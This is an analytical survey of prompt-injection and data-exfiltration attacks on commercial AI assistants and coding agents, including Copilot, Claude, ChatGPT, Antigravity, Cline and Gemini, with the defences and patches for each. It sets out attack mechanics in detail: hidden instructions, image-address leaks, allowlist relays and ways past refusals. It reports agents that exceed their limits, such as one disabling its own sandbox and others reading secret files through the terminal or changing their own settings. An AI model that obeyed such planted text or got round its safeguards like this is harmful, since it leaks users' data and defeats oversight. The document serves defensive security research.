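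dyb suggests a compromise in which Claude may follow links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. It would preserve much of the lost usefulness, and it would protect users whose search happened to return a malicious site. It would not protect someone who typed the coffee shop's address. dyb also proposes an alarm for a run of requests to one site in which each address is a single character longer than the last. That would have caught Paul's site. It would also go off on some ordinary websites, as dyb admits, and an attacker who controls the links could give them addresses that don't grow.

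Developers who build on Claude have always had a cruder safeguard, which is to limit the number of pages Claude can fetch. According to Anthropic's guide in June 2026, shortly before the fix, Claude could still open links from fetched pages, but the guide's sample code capped fetches at five. With that cap, Claude could have opened Paul's home page and then spelled four letters, which is too few for most full names but more than enough to reveal a yes-or-no fact.

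The two remaining sources of addresses also leave some risk. An attacker can get many pages of a website into a search engine's index, and Claude may open any that come up in a search. The fix doesn't address the weakness Willison pointed out in 2025, untrusted text pasted into the user's message, because that doesn't involve following links. Data could also be sent out without web_fetch. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* reported that the security company Oasis had already found that Claude could search past chats and upload them by running code.

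### Memory theft in Comet and ChatGPT

In October 2025, the browser security company LayerX had described a way to steal data from the memory of the assistant built into Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. When the victim clicked a pre-filled link written by LayerX, the assistant read its memory instead of searching the web, converted what it found to Base64 and sent it to an outside server.

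Paul needed a cover story because his instructions came from a website, which Claude has some reason to distrust. LayerX's pre-filled link needed none, but the victim had to click a link from a stranger, while Paul's site could turn up in an ordinary search. Perplexity rejected LayerX's report at the time, saying it showed no security impact.

Neither Paul's demonstration nor LayerX's measures how often such attacks succeed. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) reports how often one stage of an attack on ChatGPT succeeds. The researchers tested it as outsiders, with no access to the model or its instructions. In their scenario, the victim finds the attacker's blog through a search engine and asks ChatGPT to summarize a post. The page looks normal in a browser because its styling hides the injected text.

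They compared two ways of moving ChatGPT from the summary to the attacker's task. An older method, fake completion, inserts a false sign that the summary is finished. Their own method, exemplification, presents the user's request and the beginning of the page as only an example, then gives the attacker's task as the next item in the same pattern. Developers often teach a model a task by putting a few examples in its input, so models readily continue such patterns.

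On ChatGPT 5.3, exemplification succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (72%) and fake completion in 4 of 136 (3%). The rates measure how often ChatGPT took up the attacker's task, and none of the attempts involved leaking data. The attacker also has to guess roughly what the user will ask, because the injected text refers back to it. Every trial used the same request for a summary. All the prompts were in Korean, and small changes in tone affected the results. So 72% is probably close to the best case for the attacker. But the gap between the two methods is too large to be chance, and a defense that passes a test against fake completion could still fail badly against exemplification.

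Yang and colleagues tested the leak separately, on ChatGPT 5.2, with an invented birthday. They assumed that the service supplies facts from memory with each request, much as Claude's summary does. ChatGPT tends to refuse to put personal data in an address, so the first page sent it to a second page containing a jailbreak. ChatGPT then requested a third address containing the full birthday. The server logged all three requests within five seconds on February 3, 2026. The researchers confirm that the chain worked but give no success rate.

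This result is hard to reconcile with the address check that OpenAI had described about a week earlier, since a crawler is unlikely to have recorded an address containing that date. Yang and colleagues don't discuss the check. OpenAI may not yet have applied it to the version they used, or to that kind of request. *The Framing Gap*, published six months later, reports 48 failed attempts to make ChatGPT leak data, which suggests that leaking data this way has since become harder, but its injections were different.

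## Microsoft Copilot: leaks from a single email or a single click

In the attacks on ChatGPT and Claude, the assistant itself opened the web addresses that carried the data. An assistant that never opens a web page can still leak data, because the user's browser normally loads any image in an answer, which sends out any data in the image's address. Researchers got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot this way in 2025 and again in 2026.

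Microsoft uses the Copilot name for several assistants. Microsoft 365 Copilot is for organizations and can search an employee's mail, files and Teams chats. Copilot Personal is the consumer version. Copilot Cowork, a newer agent still in preview, also sends messages and edits files.

### EchoLeak: getting the email read

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker sends an employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, private text leaves the company as soon as the answer appears, without the employee clicking anything.

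The email has no effect until Copilot reads it, and Copilot doesn't read the whole mailbox for every question. It searches for passages that seem relevant and adds only those to the context. Many such systems use an embedding model, which converts the question and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers) that represent their meaning. For a question q and a passage p, a common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

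cos θ = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. An email about one subject is close to only a few questions, and the attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how Aim Labs made Copilot more likely to retrieve its attack email. The team wrote a very long email, expecting Copilot's software to split it into passages. Each part had a heading on a different personnel topic, such as leave or onboarding, followed by the same instructions. Copilot could therefore retrieve the attack when a user asked about any of these topics. Ravia calls this RAG spraying, after retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for systems that look up text before answering.

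Aim Labs had also considered sending misspelled copies of the instructions. A language model can read a text with some characters swapped, but an embedding model may place it far from the original. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. The team couldn't tune this method for Copilot because Microsoft had not published how its search works. The headings were enough to get the email retrieved, although Ravia gives no figure for how often they worked.

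The email contained an instruction to take the most sensitive information in Copilot's context and put it in a web address. The attacker didn't have to know what that information was. It could come from earlier messages in the chat, files Copilot had retrieved for the same question, or details loaded at the start, such as the names of the user and the company.

### The protections that failed

Microsoft used a classifier to screen text for injected instructions before the model read it. The Aim Labs email got past it by addressing its instructions to the employee and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Such an email is hard for any classifier to catch, because many ordinary business emails also tell the reader to do something.

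Microsoft also filtered Copilot's answers to remove links to outside sites. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, which uses typed symbols to mark headings, links and images. In Markdown, a link's address can go either beside the link text or on a separate line, like a footnote. The filter missed the footnote form, so Aim Labs now had an attack that worked if the employee clicked the link.

Using an image instead of a link made the click unnecessary. Markdown has the same footnote form for images, and the filter missed that too. To display the answer, the browser had to request the image from an address that Copilot had written the private text into, and the employee saw at most a broken image.

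The browser still blocked the request, because Microsoft's page had a Content Security Policy, a list that tells the browser which sites it may load images from. The list had about thirty entries, most of them Microsoft's own services. Aim Labs therefore looked for a listed service that would fetch an outside address on request. It found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams preview service worked without an invitation. The browser sent its request to Teams, which the list allowed, and Teams passed the private text on to the attacker's server.

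The attacker also had to keep Copilot from citing the email, because a citation might have made the employee suspicious. In the email, the attacker asked the recipient not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it.

The weakness in the image list is more serious than the gap in the link filter, which Microsoft could fix quickly by covering another form of Markdown. The list controlled only the browser's first destination, so any listed service that fetched URLs on request opened a route to the whole internet. To make such a list safe, a company has to know what every service on it can be made to do.

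### How serious EchoLeak was, and what Microsoft fixed

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on June 11. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the vulnerability, that customers need to take no action, and that nobody had exploited it.

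Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. The component scores in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) explain the difference. Both organizations gave 3.9 for how easy the attack was. Microsoft gave 4.7 for its impact and the database gave 3.6. Microsoft also judged that the damage reached beyond the faulty component, in which case the scoring system multiplies the sum by 1.08:

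Microsoft: 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) ≈ 9.3

National Vulnerability Database: 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5

They agreed that the attack was easy and exposed confidential data, but disagreed mainly about whether the leak stayed within one system.

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing footnote-style links and embedded images from outside text before Copilot reads it. They worked only from public material and did not reproduce the attack, so their assessments of possible defenses are expectations, not test results, even though they refer at one point to "our tests". They expect that strictly controlling where images can come from would stop the leak, but that labeling outside text as untrusted would not be enough on its own.

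They are less consistent about a rule that Copilot should answer from internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" under this rule, but their table lists the rule as not stopping the zero-click leak. The text seems right for the attack as Aim Labs built it, because Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it never retrieves. But the rule would also make Copilot ignore a client's emails when an employee asked about a project.

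Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application. Reddy and Gujral also describe earlier prompt injections as largely theoretical, which is hard to reconcile with the working attacks on commercial products since 2023. In his note on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in "a dozen different products". Its delivery was new, because the user only had to ask an ordinary question about work, whereas many earlier attacks required the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or file.

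### Reprompt: one click, then orders from a server

In January 2026 Varonis published an attack on Copilot Personal that needed no email or connector. One click on a link to Microsoft's own website ran a prompt pre-filled in the link. Copilot then sent the data out by opening web pages itself, so the attack didn't depend on an image loading. Microsoft 365 Copilot was not vulnerable.

Copilot had two safeguards against this, according to Varonis' *Reprompt*. It usually refused to open an address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from an address before opening it. Varonis got around the refusal by disguising the task as a puzzle, in which Copilot had to assemble an address from several pieces, including the user's name, and identify the bird in the picture there.

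Copilot removed sensitive data only from the first request. Varonis got around this by telling Copilot to carry out every action twice and compare the results. In a test with an invented secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first address but sent it intact in the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to save time.

At this point the attack could take only one item, and anyone who read the link could see what it was. Varonis therefore had the prompt tell Copilot to follow any instructions it found at the address, which gave the attacker's web page the apparent authority of the user. The attacker's server answered each of Copilot's requests with a new instruction, asking in turn for the time, the user's city and country, everything Copilot had learned about the user, and a summary of the last conversation. Copilot put each answer in the address of its next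 request.

The attacker could decide later what to take, so the original link did not show it. If an answer revealed that the victim worked at a bank, for example, the attacker's server could send a question about the bank. A security tool that inspected the link would find only a request for a username and a picture of a bird. The exchange continued after the victim closed the tab, presumably because Microsoft's servers were making the requests.

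Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Microsoft did not finish patching a similar attack, CoSnitch, until August 18, 2026, though Varonis had reported it in December 2025. In both attacks, a link started a prompt and Copilot sent the data out by opening a web address. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes tests in which Copilot read a password in a connected Gmail account and sent mailbox data to an outside server.

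By then, an ordinary pre-filled link only placed the prompt in the text box, and the user still had to press Enter. Varonis bypassed this step with an undocumented setting in the link's address that ran the prompt automatically. The researchers learned of the setting from a Copilot response explaining why the attack could not work. Varonis says it has seen no evidence that anyone used CoSnitch against real victims.

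### SearchLeak: the image leak returns

Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, but that product's search page also accepted pre-filled links. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) combined such a link with an image leak like EchoLeak's. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's title in the address of an image. Titles alone can be valuable because many services send login codes in them.

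To prevent this, Microsoft wrapped Copilot's answers so that the browser would display any HTML, the code that web pages are made of, as plain text. But it did so only once an answer was complete. Copilot's answers appear a few words at a time, and until the wrapping was applied, the browser processed the HTML as code and requested the image immediately. By the time the wrapping turned the image into text, the request had already sent the data.

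Varonis still had to get past the list of permitted image sites, and did so with Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing lets people search with a picture, which it fetches from any address they supply. The browser contacted Bing, which was on the list, and Bing's servers then requested the picture from the attacker's server.

Bing was already on the image list that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, but a year later Bing could still be used as Teams had been. Microsoft rated SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) critical and has patched it. Varonis recommends that companies check every permitted site for services that fetch addresses on request, and clean each answer before the browser displays any part of it.

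### Copilot Cowork: a message to oneself

Copilot Cowork can send email through Outlook, post in Teams, and create or reorganize files. It runs in Microsoft's cloud with the user's permissions, and it relies largely on Anthropic's Claude models, according to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Cowork, by contrast, runs on the user's computer.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that Cowork sends emails and Teams messages without asking when the recipient is the user, and that users have no setting to change this. A message to oneself can still leak information, because it can contain images from outside sites, which Outlook or Teams requests when the user opens the message.

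PromptArmor demonstrated the leak with a Teams message. The injected text was in a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The user had found the skill online and uploaded it, then asked Cowork to review the week's work. The skill described a supposed service that could make document previews for the review. To use it, Cowork had to collect a download link for each file and put the links in image addresses.

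These were pre-authenticated links, which let anyone who has them download the file without logging in. The attack could leak an entire spreadsheet in one address of ordinary length, because the address contained a link to the file instead of its contents. ZombieAgent, by comparison, leaked one character per request.

The attack succeeded in all five trials, but an attack that works only 55% of the time would succeed five times in a row about once in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The malicious text took up five of the skill's 81 lines. PromptArmor first let Cowork choose between Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, then repeated the attack on Opus 4.7 alone. The stronger model leaked more because it searched more thoroughly for documents the user had worked on that week.

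PromptArmor tested only an injection in a skill, though it argues that the source doesn't matter. A skill exists to give the agent instructions, so the same lines in a stranger's email might well succeed less often. The rest of the leak would work the same way wherever the instructions came from.

The user had little chance to notice, because Cowork's record of the task showed that it had sent a Teams message but did not display the malicious content, even when the user clicked on that step. People can also schedule Cowork to run regular tasks, such as a weekly review, so a poisoned skill could leak each week's files without anyone watching.

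EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Cowork leak were all possible because displaying a model's output can send a web request. The products' designers restricted what the model could do but treated what it wrote as something for the user to read. The model only has to write an address, and a browser or mail program sends the request. Removing Copilot's ability to open web pages would have stopped Reprompt, but none of these three. In Cowork's case, the program that sends the request is a separate product, so fixing the agent's chat window would not stop the leak.

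PromptArmor presented the leak as a risk of the product's design rather than a specific bug, and reports no fix. Willison (2026) linked to the findings on May 26 in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Administrators can stop Cowork from obtaining the links by blocking downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, but employees can then read those files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel. Cowork can still read the text, so an attacker could presumably have it put a name or a figure from a document into an image address. PromptArmor also advises companies to forbid the "Don't ask again" option for Cowork's actions, but that can't help with messages to the user's own account, which Cowork always sends without asking.

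## Code execution: files taken from Claude's sandbox and from Google's Antigravity

Copilot Cowork could leak a spreadsheet by sending out a link to it, but an assistant that can run code can upload the file. Claude runs its code in a sandbox, away from the user's files, while coding agents such as Google's Antigravity run commands on the machine where the developer keeps source code and passwords.

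### What running code adds to fetching a page

An assistant that can only fetch pages has to fit stolen data into web addresses. Johann Rehberger's *Claude Pirate*, on Embrace The Red, describes an attack that could upload 30 MB from Claude's sandbox at once. At ZombieAgent's rate of 5.2 bits per request, sending that much data would take about 46 million requests.

A program can also search a folder much faster than a model can read it, for instance to find the largest file or every file with "password" in its name. It can compress or encode what it finds without the copying mistakes a model makes with long strings.

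Developers' machines also hold credentials, such as API keys for cloud services, often in a settings file or in environment variables (values that the operating system passes to programs). An agent that runs commands as the developer can usually read both. An attacker who obtains the credentials can then access the cloud service directly, without the assistant.

Finally, code can change the machine in ways that outlast the conversation. For example, an injected command might edit a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. Deleting the chat or clearing the assistant's memory does not undo the edit.

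### Anthropic's own address on the allowlist

In 2025 Anthropic let programs in Claude's sandbox make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited these requests to a short allowlist of services that programmers download code from, such as npm, PyPI and GitHub. But the first address on the list was api.anthropic.com, which other companies' software uses to connect to Claude.

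That address also offers file storage, called the Files API. Each upload includes an API key, and the file goes to that key's account. The sandbox did not check that the account belonged to the person using Claude.

Rehberger put his own key in a document, along with hidden instructions. When the user asked Claude to summarize the document, Claude retrieved the user's last conversation, saved it as a file in the sandbox, and ran a few lines of code that uploaded it to Rehberger's account.

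Rehberger's attack worked on his first attempt, but Claude then refused for some time, apparently because a document containing a readable API key looked suspicious. Disguising the key did not help reliably, but surrounding the upload with harmless code did. Rehberger gives no success rate.

He reported the leak on October 25, 2025, and Anthropic's reporting program closed the case an hour later as a model safety issue outside its scope. On October 30 Anthropic said that this had been a mistake and that it does accept reports of such leaks. Classifying the leak as a model safety issue was also wrong, because better training might make Claude refuse more often, but the sandbox's configuration determines which accounts its programs can reach.

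Anthropic had warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending data to strangers, and had advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. But users who had left the setting at "Package managers only" had little reason to think they needed to watch.

### The same upload from Claude Cowork

In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can use folders on the user's computer. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose network limits again allowed connections to Anthropic's address. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Rehberger's attack still worked.

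In PromptArmor's example, the user connects a folder of confidential real estate files and uploads a Word document from the internet, presented as a skill for analyzing them. The document contains instructions in one-point white type with almost no space between the lines. When the user asks for an analysis, Cowork uploads the largest file it can find to the attacker's account. In the demonstration, this was a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of social security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval.

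PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. In another test, the stronger Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records after a user gave it a malicious guide to a software integration. PromptArmor doesn't report any failed attempts or the number of trials, so the tests show that neither model was immune but not how much safer Opus was.

Anthropic had advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files, but it also promoted the product for organizing a desktop. After the report, the company said it would update Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

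### A hidden prompt in a link

Rehberger's and PromptArmor's attacks both required the victim to open a malicious document. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026), a report for the security company Oasis, describes an attack that used a link with a pre-filled prompt instead. Claude's website did not display certain HTML tags in the text box, so an attacker could hide instructions inside one. The user saw only an ordinary request, such as one to summarize the news, but pressing Enter also sent the hidden instructions. These then became visible in the conversation, but Claude might already have acted on them.

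The instructions told Claude to search past conversations for one about the user's health and upload it. This worked in a default Claude chat with no connectors. Luz had first considered sending the stolen text as a prompt using the attacker's key, but Anthropic doesn't let customers read back prompts sent with their keys, though it does let them list their stored files. An attacker can't download an uploaded file directly but can ask Claude to repeat its contents. Luz gives the size limit as 500 MB per file, far above Rehberger's 30 MB, though both rely on Anthropic's documentation.

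The pretext was a programming lesson. The user supposedly wanted a tested example of a file upload, using a dummy key that the server would reject. If the upload were going to fail, there would be less reason for caution about the file's contents. Luz says the prompt worked consistently but gives no count.

Luz also found a way to get people to click. Anthropic's claude.com site redirected visitors to any address written into a link, and Google checks only that an advertisement's link matches the site it displays, so an attacker could buy a search advertisement that showed claude.com but led to the malicious prompt. Google also lets advertisers target a list of email addresses.

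Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw before Oasis published its report in March 2026. Luz's summary, *Claudy Day*, updated on May 27, still describes the redirect and the upload as being addressed. Oasis's follow-up, *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, reports that Anthropic has since dealt with the redirect. It mentions no fix for the upload, which its attack uses again.

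The follow-up concerns Claude's desktop app, which sent a prompt from a link without waiting for the user to press Enter. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.1.2321. The app can also have a connector that reads and writes files on the computer, and Oasis used it to run code, starting from a single click. Claude may need permission to write a file, so the injected prompt told it to do nothing at first. Later the user asked for a small program and approved saving it, but Claude had added code the user hadn't asked for, which would connect to the attacker's machine. The prompt had described this code as a debugging feature.

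### What an allowlist does not check

An allowlist that permits a destination can also let data reach other people's accounts there. In the Copilot leaks, services on Microsoft's list forwarded data to the attacker's server, whereas Anthropic's servers stored the file in the attacker's account, as they were built to do for any customer. Checking whether each listed service could forward requests would therefore have missed the problem.

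Rehberger suspects that other permitted services could also carry stolen data, although he did not demonstrate it. Anyone can open an account on GitHub or npm, for example, and publish there.

He proposes that the sandbox allow connections only to the account of the logged-in user. Software outside the sandbox would then have to check the address of each request and also check or supply its key. Docker Sandboxes, a product for isolating coding agents, already keeps keys outside and adds them to requests as they leave. But PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* (2026) reports a flaw that could send those keys to destinations the developer had never approved if someone changed a third-party add-on. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0. Protecting the key is separate from checking the account, and both still require a reliable check of the address.

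Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could fetch pages from certain trusted sites without asking the user, but it checked only whether the site's name began with a trusted name, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026). The name docs.python.org.example.com passes that check even though it belongs to whoever owns example.com. An attacker could register such a name and receive requests, possibly with private data in them. The flaw scored 7.4 out of 10 for severity, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111.

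Two faults in Claude Code's network sandbox allowed connections it should have blocked. SecurityWeek reports that, until an update on November 26, 2025, the sandbox treated a setting meant to block all outbound traffic as permission to connect anywhere. The other fault involved a null character, which some software treats as the end of a piece of text. An attacker could put this character between their own server's name and an approved site's name. The filter checked the whole string and allowed it because it ended in the approved name, but the software making the connection stopped at the null character and contacted the attacker's server. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, this flaw had existed since the sandbox became generally available on October 20, 2025. Anthropic has fixed it as well.

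An allowlist may also cover less than its user assumes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* points out that web search and page fetching in Cowork bypass the network limits. Anthropic documents this, but an administrator who has carefully restricted the sandbox could easily miss it.

### Antigravity: a poisoned integration guide

Google's Antigravity, released in November 2025, is a code editor in which a Gemini model can read and write files, run terminal commands and operate a browser. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a developer wants to connect an application to an Oracle accounting product and gives the model a link to a guide found online. The guide contains instructions in one-point type, halfway down the page, that describe a tool for visualizing code. According to the instructions, using the tool requires a few code samples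 and the developer's login details for Amazon's cloud.

Those details were in a file called .env, where developers commonly keep keys. Developers also commonly list this file in .gitignore, which tells their version-control software to leave it out when they share code. By default, Antigravity's tool for opening files would not open anything listed in .gitignore. After the agent tried the tool and failed, it printed the file's contents with a terminal command, which the restriction did not cover.

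The agent next ran a short Python program to convert the code and keys into a form that fits in a web address, and started a second agent to open that address in the browser. The browser also had an allowlist, but Google's default version included webhook.site, a testing service built to let anyone create an address and see every request sent to it. This makes it even more convenient for an attacker than an Anthropic account.

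The attack needed the browser feature to be on, but PromptArmor says it found three other leaks that did not. PromptArmor otherwise accepted the recommended settings, under which the agent decides when a plan or command needs human review. A developer watching the agent could have stopped it, but Antigravity encourages people to run several agents in the background and check on them occasionally.

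Rehberger found further problems in the same week. Google had paid about $2.4 billion to license the code of an existing editor, Windsurf, and Antigravity inherited flaws he had reported to Windsurf in May. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five problems. One let injected text leak the .env file through an image in the chat, and another let it leak the file through the page-reading tool. Antigravity also never asked for approval before using a connector, so instructions in a project-management ticket could lead to commands on the developer's computer. The instructions could be written in Unicode characters that a model reads but an editor doesn't display, and even a careful code review would then miss them.

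Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to download and run a stranger's program, but with some effort Rehberger got each of them to do it. Antigravity let the model decide which commands were safe, so no other check stopped the program from running.

### Google's answer, and what it fixed

Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in Antigravity, according to Willison's posts tagged "lethal-trifecta" (2025). It said it was working on fixes and would not pay rewards for reports of these issues. For this reason, PromptArmor did not report its findings privately. Google also warned new users about the risk of data theft, but few could have guessed from the warning that the browser's default allowlist included a service for collecting web requests sent by others.

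Willison recommends giving coding agents only keys for test accounts with strict spending limits. This is a good way to limit what a thief can do with stolen cloud keys, but it doesn't prevent the theft or protect source code.

Google did fix a more specific flaw. Antigravity's strictest setting, Secure Mode, runs commands in a sandbox and restricts network access. Pillar Security found that a built-in tool for finding files ran before those restrictions applied, so injected text could use it to execute code even in Secure Mode. Pillar reported this on January 6, 2026, and Google patched it on February 28 and paid a reward, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026).

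The image leak lasted longer. Odson and Morris (2026) reproduced a version of it in June, seven months after Rehberger's report, and described it in *Faking the Pipeline*. They put instructions in a web page's title field, which browsers show only in the tab, and disguised them as the log of a failed software build. Antigravity read a test key from the computer's environment variables and displayed an image whose address contained the key.

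Antigravity asked the user for permission to generate a "visual debug token" but showed neither the command nor the destination, and the user approved. The test favored the attacker, because the user had told Antigravity to do whatever the page said. Still, even an attentive user could not have learned from the request what they were approving, which makes this a stronger argument against the approval step than a careless approval would be. Odson and Morris see no single line of code to correct and report no fix.

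### GitHub's connector and its relatives

A coding agent can leak private code without running any. GitHub's official connector links agents to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to other services. A stranger's issue report could make an agent using this connector publish private code. Every step in that leak was within the developer's own permissions. The remedy is therefore to narrow those permissions, for example by keeping private projects out of the connector's reach. A patch to the connector could not do this without making it less useful.

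Willison describes the same pattern in a connector for Supabase, a database service. A customer files a support ticket containing instructions. When the developer asks a coding agent to list recent tickets, the agent, which has full access to the database, copies secret login tokens into a reply that the customer can read. Supabase's documentation recommends a read-only mode, which would stop this leak by preventing the agent from writing the reply. In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (July 2026) reported that hidden text in Microsoft's service for managing software projects could likewise let an attacker misuse a developer's permissions.

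### Injected text that ran code on real machines

The attacks on Claude's sandbox and Antigravity were demonstrations by researchers. The clearest case with real victims began in the GitHub project for Cline, a coding assistant.

In December 2025 Cline's developers set up Claude to sort incoming issue reports automatically. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, the software copied the report's title directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) used a copy of the project to show that a title could get Claude to install a package containing the attacker's code, and it worked in every attempt.

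The job that sorted reports had no access to the keys for publishing Cline, but it shared a cache of previously downloaded code with the job that published a new version each night. Code running in the first job could replace files in the cache with tampered ones. The nightly job would then load and run them, exposing the publishing keys.

Khan reported this on January 1, 2026, and got no answer to several messages. He published on February 9, and Cline removed the faulty setup the same day, but a key had already been stolen. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the theft to an issue that someone filed on January 28 using a prompt copied from Khan's public test project. Cline tried to cancel the stolen keys but deleted the wrong one. On February 17 someone used a stolen key that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also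 installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on every machine that downloaded it.

The tampered version was available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. That figure is plausible because Endor Labs' *Supply chain attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* reports 418,545 downloads for the preceding 30 days, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. Some downloads come from automated systems, so the number of affected people is probably lower. Endor Labs rates the impact as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the package did not start its background service. Bargury thinks the culprit was a bug hunter making a point, but the same key could have delivered something much worse.

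The injected text ran code only on Cline's build system, and users received the unwanted program through an ordinary update, not because their own assistants were deceived. Later that year, an attack aimed directly at users' agents turned up on the computer of a customer of the security company Forever. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file named AGENTS.md, the name developers use for files of instructions to coding agents. It contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package, but Forever's software blocked the installation. Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder, though a website can save a file there without asking.

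In Forever's tests, Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts when someone opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task. It first changed its own computer-wide settings, so every later session ran the attacker's command, whatever project the user opened. Claude Code resisted this file. A different file, which presented the attacker's server as a company's internal gateway, worked on Claude Code about half the time and gave Forever the user's login token.

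Many websites send their errors to a service called Sentry through an address that is public by design. Tenet Security, which also sells protection for agents, used such addresses to submit false error reports containing repair instructions. When a developer asked an agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent ran the commands in the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and says Tenet confirmed the weakness at more than 100 real targets. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent the attack.

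An attacker can keep the malicious program out of everything the agent reads. Mozilla's security group 0DIN built a code project whose setup is designed to fail and recommend a repair command, which downloads the attacker's program from the internet. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) reports that an agent such as Claude Code runs the command, giving the attacker control of the developer's account on the machine. 0DIN wants agents to show what a command will execute, because its text can look harmless.

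A sandbox helps only if the agent can't turn it off. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Help Net Security, October 2026) described a web page with a hidden command for the agent in Cursor, a code editor. The developer approved the command with one keypress, and the sandbox blocked it. The agent then switched the sandbox off and ran the command again, although the page contained no instruction to do this. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw on October 1.

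## Gemini and calendar invitations: triggering actions in connected services

Most assistants have narrower tools than a coding agent, such as tools for adding a meeting to a calendar or switching on a light. An attacker can still use these to do harm, such as deleting a meeting or opening a window. The attacker can also steal data through them, because other people can often read what an assistant writes in a shared service.

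### Private meetings copied into a new event

Google's Gemini assistant answers questions about a user's calendar by reading the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events. Some of those events come from other people, who can write anything in an invitation. *Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, released by the security company Miggo in January 2026, shows how an attacker could use this to read someone's private meetings.

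The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether Saturday was free. Gemini then loaded the relevant events, including the attacker's, and followed the instructions. It summarized all the user's meetings on a certain day, created a new event with the summary in its description, and told the user the time was free.

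With the calendar settings many companies use, the attacker could open the new event and read the summary. The most likely attacker is therefore probably a colleague, who can see the user's calendar but not the details of private meetings. A stranger could send the same invitation but might have no way to see the result. Miggo gives no success rate for the attack.

Google already used a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but it missed this one. Like the EchoLeak email, the instructions looked ordinary. They read like a user asking for help with a chore they normally did by hand. The request was malicious because an attacker had written it and would read the summary. Google confirmed the flaw and has mitigated it, according to Miggo, which does not say how.

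### A leak without a web request

OpenAI's address check, Anthropic's limit on links and Microsoft's list of image sites all restrict requests to outside servers. Google had a similar protection. The company explained in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) that Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, so a leak like EchoLeak's would not work.

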